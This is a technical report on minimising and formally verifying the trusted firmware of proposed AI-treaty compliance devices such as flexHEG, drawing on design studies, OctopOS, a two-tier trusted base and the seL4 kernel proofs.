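# Minimizing and Formally Verifying the Trusted Code in AI Treaty Verification Firmware

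## Firmware that checks AI treaty rules, and why its code must be trusted

AI treaty verification means checking that states keep to an agreement on how they build or use artificial intelligence. Agreements that limit the training of AI models are still proposals. Many focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips (AI accelerators) running for weeks or months. Some would put a small auxiliary processor beside each chip. Its firmware, the low-level code stored on a device to start and control the hardware, would check compliance with the agreed rules. Every party to the treaty would then depend on that code, including states that did not help write it and distrust the people who did.

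Work on verifying AI treaties usually considers two rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China would each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. Such an agreement might forbid either side to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications that training consists of) without the other's consent. A state that held back alone could lose its lead, which is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that such agreements may not be possible without verification. Inspectors with full access to every data centre could settle most doubts about compliance, but they would also see the models, training data and code, which neither government wants to reveal to its main competitor.

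### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed device that would take the inspectors' place. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sketched a "compliance processor" that could sit in the path of instructions to the main chip, with firmware that several parties would renew together. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) developed the idea at length in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned.

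In this design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and an auxiliary processor called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor observes the chip and checks or enforces the rules. It sits between the chip and the outside world, so data and instructions pass through it in both directions. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys, including the key the device uses to sign its claims. A harsher setting would also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, leaving it unusable.

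Three devices might sign claims that they performed X, Y and Z operations towards an intermediate result. The guarantee processors add these up and sign a new claim that the result took X+Y+Z operations, then a less specific one that it took fewer than the treaty limit. Only the last claim needs to leave the data centre, so a foreign government learns that the model is under the limit but nothing about how its makers built it.

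"Flexible" means that the parties could replace the monitoring rules by sending new firmware. A monitoring rule is a treaty condition that the firmware checks, such as the limit on training compute. A device might accept an update only if an agreed number of states had signed it, and it might stop working if its owner skipped updates for, say, three months.

This relies on two techniques already common in commercial hardware. Secure boot runs each stage of a device's start-up code only if that stage's signature is valid. Attestation is a device's signed statement of which code it is running. With both, a government can check that a chip in another country is running the same firmware its own experts have read. Attestation only identifies the code, so the experts still have the more difficult task of judging whether it is any good.

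### Reporting a breach and blocking it

A flexHEG can be used for verification, where the firmware reports what the chip has done, or for enforcement, where the firmware blocks forbidden workloads. The same bug has different consequences in the two cases.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering companion to the main proposal, gives an example of a counter that runs too high. One chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each device keeps a single running total, the first chip adds the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and records 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations between them. Under verification, this error leads to a false accusation, which the accused state can answer by opening more detailed logs, though doing so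 gives up some secrecy. Under enforcement, the error stops a lawful training run. Because every device has the same firmware, it could stop many lawful runs in the same week.

A counter can also undercount. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes for each operation count. With the more common 8 bytes, the counter would overflow at about 1.8 × 10^19 and restart from zero, which would take roughly five hours on a chip performing 10^15 operations a second. A reporting device would then sign reports showing compliance for a state in breach. Other evidence might still expose the breach. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including power sensors, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. A blocking device with the same flaw would never block, even though enforcement is meant to work when the owner no longer cares about exposure. Petrie and Aarne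 expect that a state openly breaking its commitments could assign thousands of experts to look for such flaws, then exploit one across its entire fleet.

Enforcement also needs more code. For reporting, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough, and owners can install updates when they like, because the attestation reveals which version they run. A device that must bind an unwilling owner needs a way to force updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and specify a minimum firmware version. These require a reliable clock, a licence checker and a cut-off switch, all of which can fail, and the switch could also be misused to cause harm. Petrie and colleagues point out that devices used only for verification give states no new coercive power. Baker and colleagues, who are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, suggest requiring several parties to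 approve any enforcement action.

### Which code counts as trusted

Trusted code is the code whose failure could break the treaty guarantee. It is called trusted because the parties rely on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. This code and the hardware it relies on form the trusted computing base.

A device might guarantee that no signed report understates the number of operations. One routine counts operations, another signs the report, and a network driver sends it. A mistake in the counter breaks the guarantee, and so does a signing routine that leaks its key. Bugs in the driver do not break it. If the driver garbles a report, the signature no longer matches, so the inspector rejects the report and asks for another. A bad driver can also lose or delay reports, which the inspector will notice, but it cannot produce a false report that passes the check.

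This holds only if the driver cannot reach the memory that holds the counter and the key. On a shared processor, an isolation kernel blocks that access. It is a small privileged program that keeps other programs from reading or altering each other. The kernel is therefore part of the trusted code, even though it neither counts nor signs anything. Which code must be trusted also depends on what the treaty guarantees. If the treaty also promises that a compliant chip will keep running, a driver that loses licence messages can break that promise, so the driver becomes trusted code too.

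The argument for keeping the trusted code small is that it reduces the audit burden, the work each party must do before it can rely on that code. Petrie and Aarne argue for a dedicated guarantee processor partly for this reason. It can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, it has less need for speed, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing trade secrets. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that one enclosed processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of checking blocks spread over a chip, but creates a single point of failure.

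A reviewer from a rival state has several things to fear in that code. The most ordinary is an accidental flaw, such as a buffer overflow or the short counter described above. Whoever finds such a flaw first can exploit it.

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives its maker access or control. The states under inspection may well help design the device, which Petrie and Aarne consider a significant difficulty because a participant could disguise a weakness as an innocent engineering choice. A backdoor could help its maker cheat, or it could sabotage the other side's chips, either openly when it receives a signal or by introducing small errors that spoil research for months.

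A rule can also do more than the parties agreed to, even if its code is public and free of bugs. For example, an update described as a compute limit could also make devices report their location. Dalrymple originally envisioned a first ruleset that would restrict all later ones, so that no update could add such a requirement. Petrie and colleagues judged this probably infeasible for early versions. It would require a formal language that precisely defines terms like "phoning home" or "adding a backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can change and that is correct from the first day.

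### What a proof covers

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that code or a design meets a written specification. (It shares only a word with treaty verification.) A function that Petrie and Aarne give in outline, which decides whether enough parties have approved a firmware update, is short enough to show how it works. In condensed form:

```
def approve(update, signatures, authorised, k):
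    valid = set()
    for name, sig in signatures:
        if name in authorised and verify(update, sig, authorised[name]):
            valid.add(name)
            if len(valid) >= k:
                return True
    return False
```

Here `authorised` lists the parties with their public keys, and k is the number of approvals required. The specification, which states precisely what the code must do, is that `approve` returns True exactly when the supplied signatures include a valid signature on this update for each of at least k different names on the authorised list.

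The proof relies on a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop: `valid` contains exactly the authorised names whose valid signatures have been found so far, and there are fewer than k of them. It holds at first because the set is empty. Each pass adds a name only if the signature is valid, and the set counts a repeated name once. If the set reaches k members, the function correctly returns True. If the signatures run out first, fewer than k parties approved, and the function correctly returns False.

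This argument fails at its first step when k is 0, because an empty set does not have fewer than 0 members. The specification would then require True for an update with no signatures, while the code returns False. The error is harmless here because the code refuses the update, but a proof checker will reject the proof until someone adds the condition that k is at least 1. If the function used a plain tally instead of a set, one state could approve its own update by submitting its signature k times. That version cannot be proved correct, and an attempt to prove it would fail at the line with the mistake.

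People often build these proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL with a small core that checks them. A government that distrusts its rival can run its own copy of the checker, so it need not trust whoever wrote the proof. A model checker takes less human effort because it automatically searches a program's possible states for violations of a property. It could try every combination of five signers and up to six signatures and print any case that violates the property, though longer lists of signatures would need a further argument.

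Real firmware would use fixed arrays in a language such as C instead of Python sets, and a compiler would turn that code into machine code. A refinement proof shows that a more abstract version of a program allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. A chain of these proofs can link the one-sentence specification to the instructions on the chip. The isolation kernel seL4 is the best-known software with such proofs. If the chain is complete, reviewers can spend their time on the specification and the assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the code.

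The proof of `approve` rests on assumptions that also need checking. It assumes that `verify` is correct, that nobody can forge a signature or steal a key, that nobody has altered the list of parties, and that the processor runs the code correctly. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack that works even if the code is perfect. An attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the instant of the signature check, and on an unprotected device the check then passes when it should fail.

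The specification can also be wrong. It counts names, but the treaty presumably means states, so a government with two names on the list could vote twice and the proof would still hold. The specification also omits version numbers, so an old, properly signed update with a well-known flaw would pass. The device needs separate protection against reinstalling old versions.

A proof can therefore rule out accidental flaws in the code it covers, as well as any backdoor in that code that would violate the specification. It cannot rule out a backdoor in the silicon. It also does not protect against an overreaching rule if the specification contains the overreach, because the proof would only show that the code implements the rule correctly. Some rules have no specification yet. Petrie and colleagues doubt that many safety properties of advanced AI systems can, at least at first, be defined precisely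 enough for a device to check.

### The state of prototypes

As of April 2026, no project appears to have published firmware for the guarantee processor in a flexHEG or comparable treaty device, let alone proofs about that firmware. It is unclear whether any project has released code since then.

Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use from outside the accelerator, far short of a processor that inspects the data path and signs claims. Ansari, writing in April 2026, classifies on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. This means level 2 or 3 on engineers' nine-step readiness scale. An undated essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years to reach level 5 or 6, a prototype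 shown to work in a relevant environment. One of the flexHEG authors wrote the essay, so this modest assessment of the technology's current state comes from within the project.

The early schedules now look optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could likely be designed and tested in less than two years, and Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027.

Related products are further along, but they are designed for a different threat. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using the confidential-computing features in current chips to build records of how a model was trained. When they wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its version of those features could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and a state that owns the data centre could tamper with the chips for as long as it wanted. They also say that some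 security logic on Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified. However, the designs are generally proprietary, and a rival government has little reason to rely on a proof that outsiders cannot rerun. For now, evidence on how small treaty firmware could be, and how much of it people could prove correct, has to come from software written for other purposes.

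## Design studies: which functions the trusted code must contain

The published designs for treaty devices describe the devices' tasks in enough detail to list the functions the firmware needs. One of the shortest lists comes from an export-control proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which describes a chip that halts once it has done a licensed amount of work.

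Each licence is a small signed file that specifies a number of clock cycles, the chip it applies to and an ID number. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the ID is higher than any it has accepted before. It then stores the ID, so the licence can't be reused, and counts cycles until the allowance runs out. Even this simple rule relies on secure boot, a signature check, protected memory, a counter and a way to stop the chip.

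The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) needs fewer trusted functions because it checks only that the chip has a current authorisation. It puts the check in fixed circuits, with thousands of copies on each chip, and Petrie estimates that each copy would take fewer than 40,000 transistors. The circuits contain no rule about what the chip may compute, so they cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

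A treaty device also reports to a foreign government, so it needs a private signing key and attestation. Its rules can change, so it needs a way to approve updates. If it shares a processor with other software, it needs isolation. Many rules require a clock, logs and drivers that read measurements from the AI chip.

### What an attacker gains from each failure

A flaw in the boot code undermines everything that runs after it. An attacker who gets past the signature check can load firmware that miscounts operations and signs the result with the device's genuine key. Boot code therefore has to stay in the trusted code, and its first stage is the hardest part to correct. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn this stage into read-only memory, which cannot be updated, and that Apple's boot memory has had unpatchable flaws. The first stage also measures itself for attestation,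 so a malicious version could report the measurement of a clean one. Baker and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart layer by layer and scanning the memory, ideally only the part that holds the first stage. Keeping that stage short would reduce the amount of memory to scan.

An attacker who defeats update approval can replace the rules. The trusted code must therefore include the check of the parties' signatures, but any channel can deliver the update, because a changed file will fail that check. The manufacturer can usually sign firmware too, which gives an attacker a second way to replace the rules. Baker and colleagues think the parties would need a secure way to revoke the manufacturer's key.

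If the device's signing key leaks, an attacker can use an ordinary computer to produce reports that show compliance, without involving the chip. In Petrie and Aarne's design for a cluster of flexHEGs, each device encrypts its outgoing data with one session key, which it shares with every device that receives the data. An attacker who breaks into one device could then read or forge traffic from all the devices that send to it. Key storage and the code that signs attestations must therefore stay in the trusted code, though untrusted software can carry the requests and replies.

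In cryptographic code, a signature check that accepts a bad signature lets in forged updates and licences, and a predictable random number generator makes keys easy to guess. Petrie and Aarne suggest AES-GCM, a fast encryption method that combines the key with a number the device must never reuse. A single repeat could reveal the key, so the code that chooses these numbers is trusted even if a separate circuit does the encryption. They estimate that encrypting the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, or about 11% for all traffic to its memory. A dedicated circuit would spare the processor this work and shorten the trusted code, but reviewers would have to inspect the circuit because it would still belong to the trusted computing base.

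If trusted and untrusted programs share a processor and isolation fails, a bug in any of them can expose the signing key or change the operation count.

An owner who controls the clock could keep an expired licence in force. The export-control proposal counts cycles instead, and suggests comparing the chip's several hardware clocks to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could leave a cycle-counting chip idle to save up its allowance. A limit on total operations needs no clock, though a monthly limit does. An inspector can also check that a report is fresh without a clock, by sending a new random number for the device to include in its signature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Wilde and colleagues (2026) that gave programs in protected areas of a processor trusted time, protection against old versions and secure migration, using about 750 lines of trusted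 code.

Measurement drivers are more dangerous than network drivers because if one returns a falsely low reading, the device signs a false report with a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify memory readings that pass through several other components on the way to the guarantee processor, whereas power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes. Designers can move a measurement driver out of the trusted code only if the device has another way to check the driver's readings.

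Rule evaluation decides whether the measurements comply. A mistake there lets an attacker disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues describe moving this function to a separate computer. The device would only sign a record of its data, which the computer would test later. Both sides would have to secure that computer, because the record could contain the owner's models and code. The evaluation code would still be trusted, but it would no longer share a processor with the signing key.

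An attacker who can delete log entries can hide a whole training run, but most of the log can still be kept in untrusted storage. Petrie and Aarne guess that a detailed log might grow by 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or about 78 gigabytes in 90 days. The device could keep this log in ordinary memory and store a short hash, a digital fingerprint of the log, in protected memory. If someone changed the log, it would no longer match the stored hash. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping a protected count of the signed records that each chip has produced, so that an inspector would notice a missing one. The owner could still destroy the log, so the treaty would have to treat a missing log as a breach.

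### Requirements for the flexHEG processor

Petrie and Aarne call for a guarantee processor that can do much more than store keys and check signatures. They would like it to keep up with one streaming multiprocessor, a block of arithmetic units that Nvidia repeats 192 times on its Blackwell chip. That would give it about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, although they add that "less could be workable".

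The processor would use this power to repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. Suppose it repeats one in 192 and the owner cannot predict which. If the owner falsifies m calculations of equal size, the chance that the processor misses all of them is (191/192)^m, which falls to 5% at about 574 falsified calculations. With half the power, it would fall to 5% at about 1,150, which is still very few for a training run. The power requirement could therefore probably be lowered, at least for catching large-scale cheating, and a slower processor could be simpler and easier to audit.

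Several other requirements are for hardware. The processor needs a secure random number generator, protection against voltage attacks and enough permanent memory for months of logs. It should be able to run the same instructions on duplicate processors and compare the results. If it sits in the network card, which Petrie and Aarne consider the most promising place for outside developers, it must also encrypt data at 800 or ideally 1,600 gigabits a second, or securely control a separate circuit that can. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority result, so that one bad processor could not approve a forbidden workload alone. However, they note that extra processors may give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the chip.

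They estimate 2 to 4 person-years to analyse existing processors, then 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source processor block that manufacturers could include in their own chips. The project would include security testing and, if possible, an outside audit, but their description does not mention machine-checked proofs. They estimate most of the software separately, at about 24 person-years for describing and checking workloads and another 4 for basic rules.

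The lower figures probably depend on reusing earlier work. Petrie and Aarne name OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, as a possible starting point. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that the chip, after seven years of development, was on sale inside Chromebooks. OpenTitan is a root of trust, the part of a device that its other security features rely on. It could supply much of the design for boot, keys and cryptography, but a treaty device would also need to measure an AI chip and repeat some of its calculations.

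### Giving each task its own hardware

Separate hardware can replace an isolation kernel. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype smartphone computer and its operating system, OctopOS. Ordinary apps run on the main processor. There are also seven small processors, each with its own memory. Two run sensitive programs, four control input and output devices, and one allocates resources. The processors communicate through hardware queues called mailboxes.

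When a sensitive program needs the network, the resource manager resets the network processor and lends the program that processor's mailbox for a limited time. The program reads a status register to confirm that nothing else can use the mailbox, and uses attestation to check which code the network processor has loaded. The resource manager cannot take the mailbox back early. Afterwards the network processor resets again, which clears anything the program left behind.

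Yao and colleagues distinguish strong trust from weak trust. A strongly trusted component must withstand hostile inputs, while a weakly trusted one only has to work correctly when nobody is attacking it. With exclusive use, most of the machine needs only weak trust, including the 7,217 lines of code that run the network processor. OctopOS and an emulator for its hardware come to about 39,000 lines of C, but the shared hardware that must resist attack has only 800 lines of Python and 1,630 lines of Verilog, a hardware design language. The team formally verified this hardware with about 3,000 lines of additional code, and found and fixed an error in the logic for lending mailboxes in the process.

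These figures cover only part of the trusted base. The user must also strongly trust the sensitive program, its supporting library, the boot code and the attestation chip. If the program has to run at fixed intervals and save data between sessions, the user must strongly trust the resource manager and storage software as well. A treaty device that must renew licences on time would have the same problem.

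Weak trust also assumes that nobody has planted a backdoor, which rival states cannot take for granted. These states could spend less effort looking for accidental flaws in the weakly trusted parts, but would still have to inspect them for deliberate ones. Yao and colleagues do not consider physical attacks, so a treaty device would also need a sealed enclosure.

The extra hardware would add only 1% to 2% to a modern phone chip. But in the prototype, a sensitive program could send only 0.57 megabits a second over the network, compared with 943 for ordinary software. The team had added a delay to avoid a suspected bug in a supplier's component, and expected to be able to make the connection about ten times faster. Even at that speed, the mailboxes would suit licences and short reports much better than the data path of an AI chip.

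### A small core with a larger second tier

*Protocols for a two-tiered trusted computing base* (Moreira-Sanchez, Ryan and Garcia, 2022) describes a University of Birmingham design for network equipment such as routers, which splits the trusted base by how much protection each function needs. The minimal core is a tamper-resistant processor with its own memory that holds long-term keys and handles boot, attestation and recovery. The extended tier runs on the main processor, where it holds short-lived keys and offers more complex services.

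At start-up, the main processor loads the extended tier into memory and halts. The core hashes that code and lets the processor continue only if the result matches the expected value. The extended tier then checks the operating system in the same way. Since routers rarely restart, the core also measures the extended tier while it runs, and blocks changes to the code during each measurement. If the result is wrong, the core forces a restart into a safe state.

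On a treaty device, the core could hold the keys and approve updates while the extended tier evaluated the rules. Reviewers could then study a new rule without auditing the core again. They would still need to trust the rule's code, because the core can detect replaced code but not mistakes in the original. Measuring the code would also miss an attack that changes only the program's data.

The Birmingham team verified the security properties of their protocols with ProVerif, an automatic verifier. The proofs cover a model of the messages between components, and do not show that any firmware follows the model. They also assume that the core is sound, that the vendor's secrets are safe and that nobody interferes when the manufacturer first loads the firmware. Rival states could not simply accept the last two assumptions if one of them controlled the vendor. Each update to the core uses up one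 microscopic fuse, which discourages frequent updates and is another reason to keep rules in the outer tier.

### Checking untrusted parts and moving functions off the chip

A driver or memory chip can stay untrusted if a small piece of trusted code can check its output. The Birmingham design stores the core's firmware on an external memory chip that a physical attacker might reach. The core encrypts the contents, adds an authentication code, and compares the version number with a counter in its own fuses. These checks let the core reject altered or outdated firmware, though the external chip can still fail or lose data.

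Other designs move the monitoring off the AI chip. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use. The inspecting state could choose suppliers it trusts and buy simpler devices designed primarily for security, although Baker and colleagues caution that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record. Taps and sensors infer the chip's activity from outside, so their results are less precise. A tap also cannot interpret encrypted traffic without the key.

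*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic for later verification. The design is meant to show that no undeclared workload ran, but it does not establish whether the declared workloads complied with the rules. Another computer must still analyse the recordings. Moving functions off the chip makes the device smaller, but both states must still trust the analysis code.

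### Formal verification within the whole stack

Baker and colleagues consider the full stack, from applications and the operating system down to firmware and hardware. For each layer, the parties would need to see the design, confirm that the real device matches it, search it for vulnerabilities and fix what they find. Formal verification is one way to search for vulnerabilities, along with red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) and ordinary testing. It cannot replace the check that the device matches the design.

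They list it as "formal verification of narrow design", with improved proof tools, and mark it as one of the more challenging options. They say the work is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex software or hardware, but think progress in AI could reduce the labour needed.

The size of existing operating systems shows why narrow designs matter. Linux has millions of lines of code, and more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it have become known in recent years despite decades of scrutiny. Baker and colleagues propose a specialised operating system without a graphical interface, most drivers or elaborate resource management. They also point to open-source hypervisors with tens of thousands of lines of code. Hypervisors are programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine. A security expert they interviewed was confident that a hypervisor such as KVM would suit high-stakes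 uses after extensive auditing. However, KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a device using it would also rely on the surrounding kernel code.

The table sorts the functions by whether a treaty device can do without them. The sizes come from different kinds of systems written in different programming languages, so their sum would not be the size of treaty firmware. A dash means these design studies give no comparable figure.

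| Needed for | Function | What can leave the trusted code | Size of a comparable component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule | Boot and protection against old versions | Nothing | About 750 lines for version protection, trusted time and migration together (second-hand figure in *The Open-Weight Paradox*) |
| Every rule, if the firmware can change | Update approval | Delivery of updates | Under 30 lines of pseudocode, without the signature check (Petrie and Aarne) |
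| Every rule | Key storage and attestation | Transport of requests and reports | – |
| Every rule | Cryptography and random numbers | Bulk encryption, to a dedicated circuit | Under 40,000 transistors for a circuit that checks licences (estimate, Petrie) |
| Every rule | Chip measurement | Drivers whose readings the device can check | – |
| Rules with deadlines or rates | Clock | Proof that a report is fresh, using the inspector's random number | Part of the 750 lines above |
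| Rules whose logs must stay secret from inspectors | Rule evaluation on the device | All of it, if both sides secure another computer | – |
| Removable | Isolation kernel | All of it, if trusted functions have their own processors | Tens of thousands of lines for a small hypervisor (Baker and colleagues); 2,430 lines of hardware code for the OctopOS alternative (Yao and colleagues) |
| Removable, unless the treaty guarantees delivery | Network driver | All of it, if the device signs its reports | 7,217 lines in OctopOS |
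| Removable, unless the treaty guarantees availability | Log storage | All except a hash and a record count | 1,091 lines for storage in OctopOS |

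## Proofs of isolation kernels: seL4 and the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Monitoring rules are the part of a treaty device's firmware most likely to change, and many will probably be added without a proof. An isolation kernel would let such a rule run on the same device as the signing key and the update logic without giving it access to either. A bug in the rule could still cause a wrong verdict on compliance, but the parties would not have to re-examine the rest of the firmware each time a rule changed.

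This only works if the kernel is sound. seL4 is much smaller than the hypervisors that Baker and colleagues point to because it is a microkernel, which handles only basic jobs such as allocating memory and processor time and passing messages. Drivers, file systems and everything else run on top of it as ordinary programs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the proof of seL4's C code was completed on 29 July 2009 and was the first such proof for any kernel.

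### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, from a mathematical specification down to machine code. For example, they differ in how they describe the scheduler, the routine that chooses which thread (a running program or part of one) runs next.

The abstract specification defines the result of each kernel operation in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, but not how the kernel produces it. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. In the executable model, the scheduler keeps a queue of ready threads for each priority level and takes the first thread from the highest-priority queue that is not empty. The seL4 team wrote this model as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and translated it into Isabelle automatically. The C code stores the queues as linked lists and includes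 some optimizations for speed. A compiler turns the C code into machine code.

To prove refinement between two of these levels, the team defined when a state at one level matches a state at the other. They then showed that, starting from matching states, every step at the detailed level has a permitted counterpart at the abstract level, and that the two steps end in matching states. The same is therefore true of any sequence of steps. For example, when the scheduler picks the first thread in the highest queue, that step has a permitted counterpart because the thread is one of those the specification allows the scheduler to pick.

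The argument assumes that every thread in a queue is ready. If the routine that suspends a thread did not remove it from its queue, the scheduler could pick a suspended thread, which the specification forbids, and the proof would fail at the suspend routine. Much of the work was finding invariants (statements that must remain true throughout) like this assumption about queues, and proving that every kernel operation preserves them.

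The proof also rules out classes of common errors in the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences, memory leaks and operations whose result C leaves undefined. According to *Proof Statistics* from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built seL4, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main C verification began. The verification then found another 144.

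So far, the parties would still have to trust the compiler, which is a tempting place for a backdoor because reviewers would not see it in the source code. For some processors, an automatic tool checks that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does. It combines two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, with two automatic solvers, SONOLAR and Z3. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the solvers offer less assurance than the proof assistants, but considers the combination very strong. A government that reruns this check does not need to trust whoever supplied the compiler.

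### How much there is to read

When the team finished the first proof, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language that corresponds directly to machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The team wrote about 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof script, or roughly 27 for each verified line of C. Trustworthy Systems estimated the whole effort at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. By 2015, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines. The verified code is now about 10,000 lines.

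Reviewers can rely on the proof without reading its script, because the proof checker checks it, but they do have to read the specification. The team's 2009 conference paper on the proof gives the specification's length as about 4,900 lines of Isabelle, nearly two-thirds that of the verified C. The specification is easier to read than the C because it has no pointers or shortcuts, but the proof of functional correctness saves reviewers less reading than its reputation might suggest. A specification that long could also contain a flaw or a deliberate leak.

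### Integrity and confidentiality

The team therefore also proved that the specification itself isolates programs from each other. These theorems depend on a policy that describes which components may affect which others.

Suppose a guarantee processor runs a monitoring rule, a signer that holds the device's key, and a network driver. The rule can write its verdict into a buffer that the signer reads, and the signer can place signed reports in another buffer for the driver. These buffers are the only connections between the three programs. seL4 records these permissions as capabilities, tokens that the kernel keeps for each program. Each identifies an object, such as a page of memory, and the operations the program may perform on it.

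The integrity theorem limits what a program can change. If the kernel moves from state σ to state σ′ while component *a* is running, then for every object *x* one of two things is true:

- σ′(*x*) = σ(*x*), so *x* has not changed, or
- the policy allows *a* to change *x*.

Even a malicious rule can therefore corrupt only its own memory and its verdict buffer. No sequence of requests to the kernel lets it change the key, the update logic or the other programs.

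The confidentiality theorem limits what information a program can obtain. If two copies of the device differ only in their signing keys, the rule can observe no difference between them at the start. The theorem implies that this remains true after any number of steps, provided that the policy allows no information to flow from the signer to the rule. The rule therefore cannot obtain even one bit of the key, because that bit would distinguish the two copies.

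The driver does receive information from the rule, but only after the signer has handled it. The theorem allows this because a policy can let information flow from the rule to the signer and from the signer to the driver without permitting a direct flow from the rule to the driver. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that employed the team at the time, described the theorem as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. The theorem covered 8,830 lines of C.

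Refinement alone would not have extended confidentiality from the specification to the code, because the original specification let the scheduler pick any ready thread. An implementation could have picked one thread when a bit of the key was 0 and another when it was 1. That code would have been a correct refinement, since the specification allowed both choices, but other programs could have learned the key from the order in which they ran. The team had to remove such choices from the specification before the confidentiality proof could work.

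The 2013 theorem came with restrictions that would affect a treaty device. It required turning off direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Programs could not receive interrupts from devices, so a driver would have to keep checking whether its device had anything new. The communication channels between partitions also had to stay fixed. The confidentiality guarantee applies only between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel gives fixed turns on the processor, and it does not cover timing.

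All of this assumes that the system is configured correctly. If a developer gives the rule a capability to the page that holds the key, seL4 will let the rule read the key. The seL4 project has a language called capDL for describing every capability in a fixed system, and a start-up program that configures the system to match the description. That program also has a proof on one 32-bit Arm configuration. The parties would have to review the capDL description themselves, since a single extra line could give the rule access to the key.

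### What the proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation now counts about 340 lines of Arm assembly in the kernel, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly. The proofs assume that these lines are correct. The proofs also start only after the kernel has loaded and reached a consistent state, so they do not cover the 1,200 lines of boot code. That leaves about 1,540 lines for people to check by hand, which is reasonable for several independent teams, although the lines include some of the kernel's hardest code to read.

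The proofs also assume that the processor's caches and the buffer that stores recent address translations work as expected. They further assume that the hardware behaves as documented and that nobody tampers with it. Even if all these assumptions hold, timing channels remain open.

The kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs, and that use is fully proved. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The team proved a set of conditions under which this causes no trouble, but the proof in Isabelle does not guarantee that the set is complete. The foundation writes that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". Rival governments could hardly accept that assurance, so their experts would have to check the conditions themselves.

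These gaps have let defects through. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a crash, rated critical, that affected all previous versions on one family of 32-bit Arm processors, including configurations with proofs. If a program requested cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, the kernel would access that memory and crash the whole system. The proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct, so the defect did not invalidate it. A program needs permission to map and unmap memory to cause the crash, and the project's two frameworks for building fixed systems do not grant that permission to their components. A treaty device with a similarly fixed layout would probably have been safe, but only because of its configuration.

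The release also fixed an error in how a register was saved and restored when the processor switched between threads. The error could let one thread overwrite another's value. For the next version, 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several problems.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was completed. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, such as boot code and code that relies on hardware assumptions. These are the project's own reports, but its code and proofs have been open since 2014, so outsiders have had a fair chance to disprove them.

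### Coverage by type of processor

A kernel proof applies only to particular configurations, so the choice of processor matters. The most complete chain of proofs is for the i.MX 6, an older 32-bit Arm chip. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the project's later announcements. "No" means the project does not list a finished proof.

| Property | Arm, 32-bit (i.MX 6) | Arm, 64-bit | RISC-V, 64-bit | x86, 64-bit |
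|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code matches the specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof includes the shortcut for common messages | Yes | Yes | In progress | No |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
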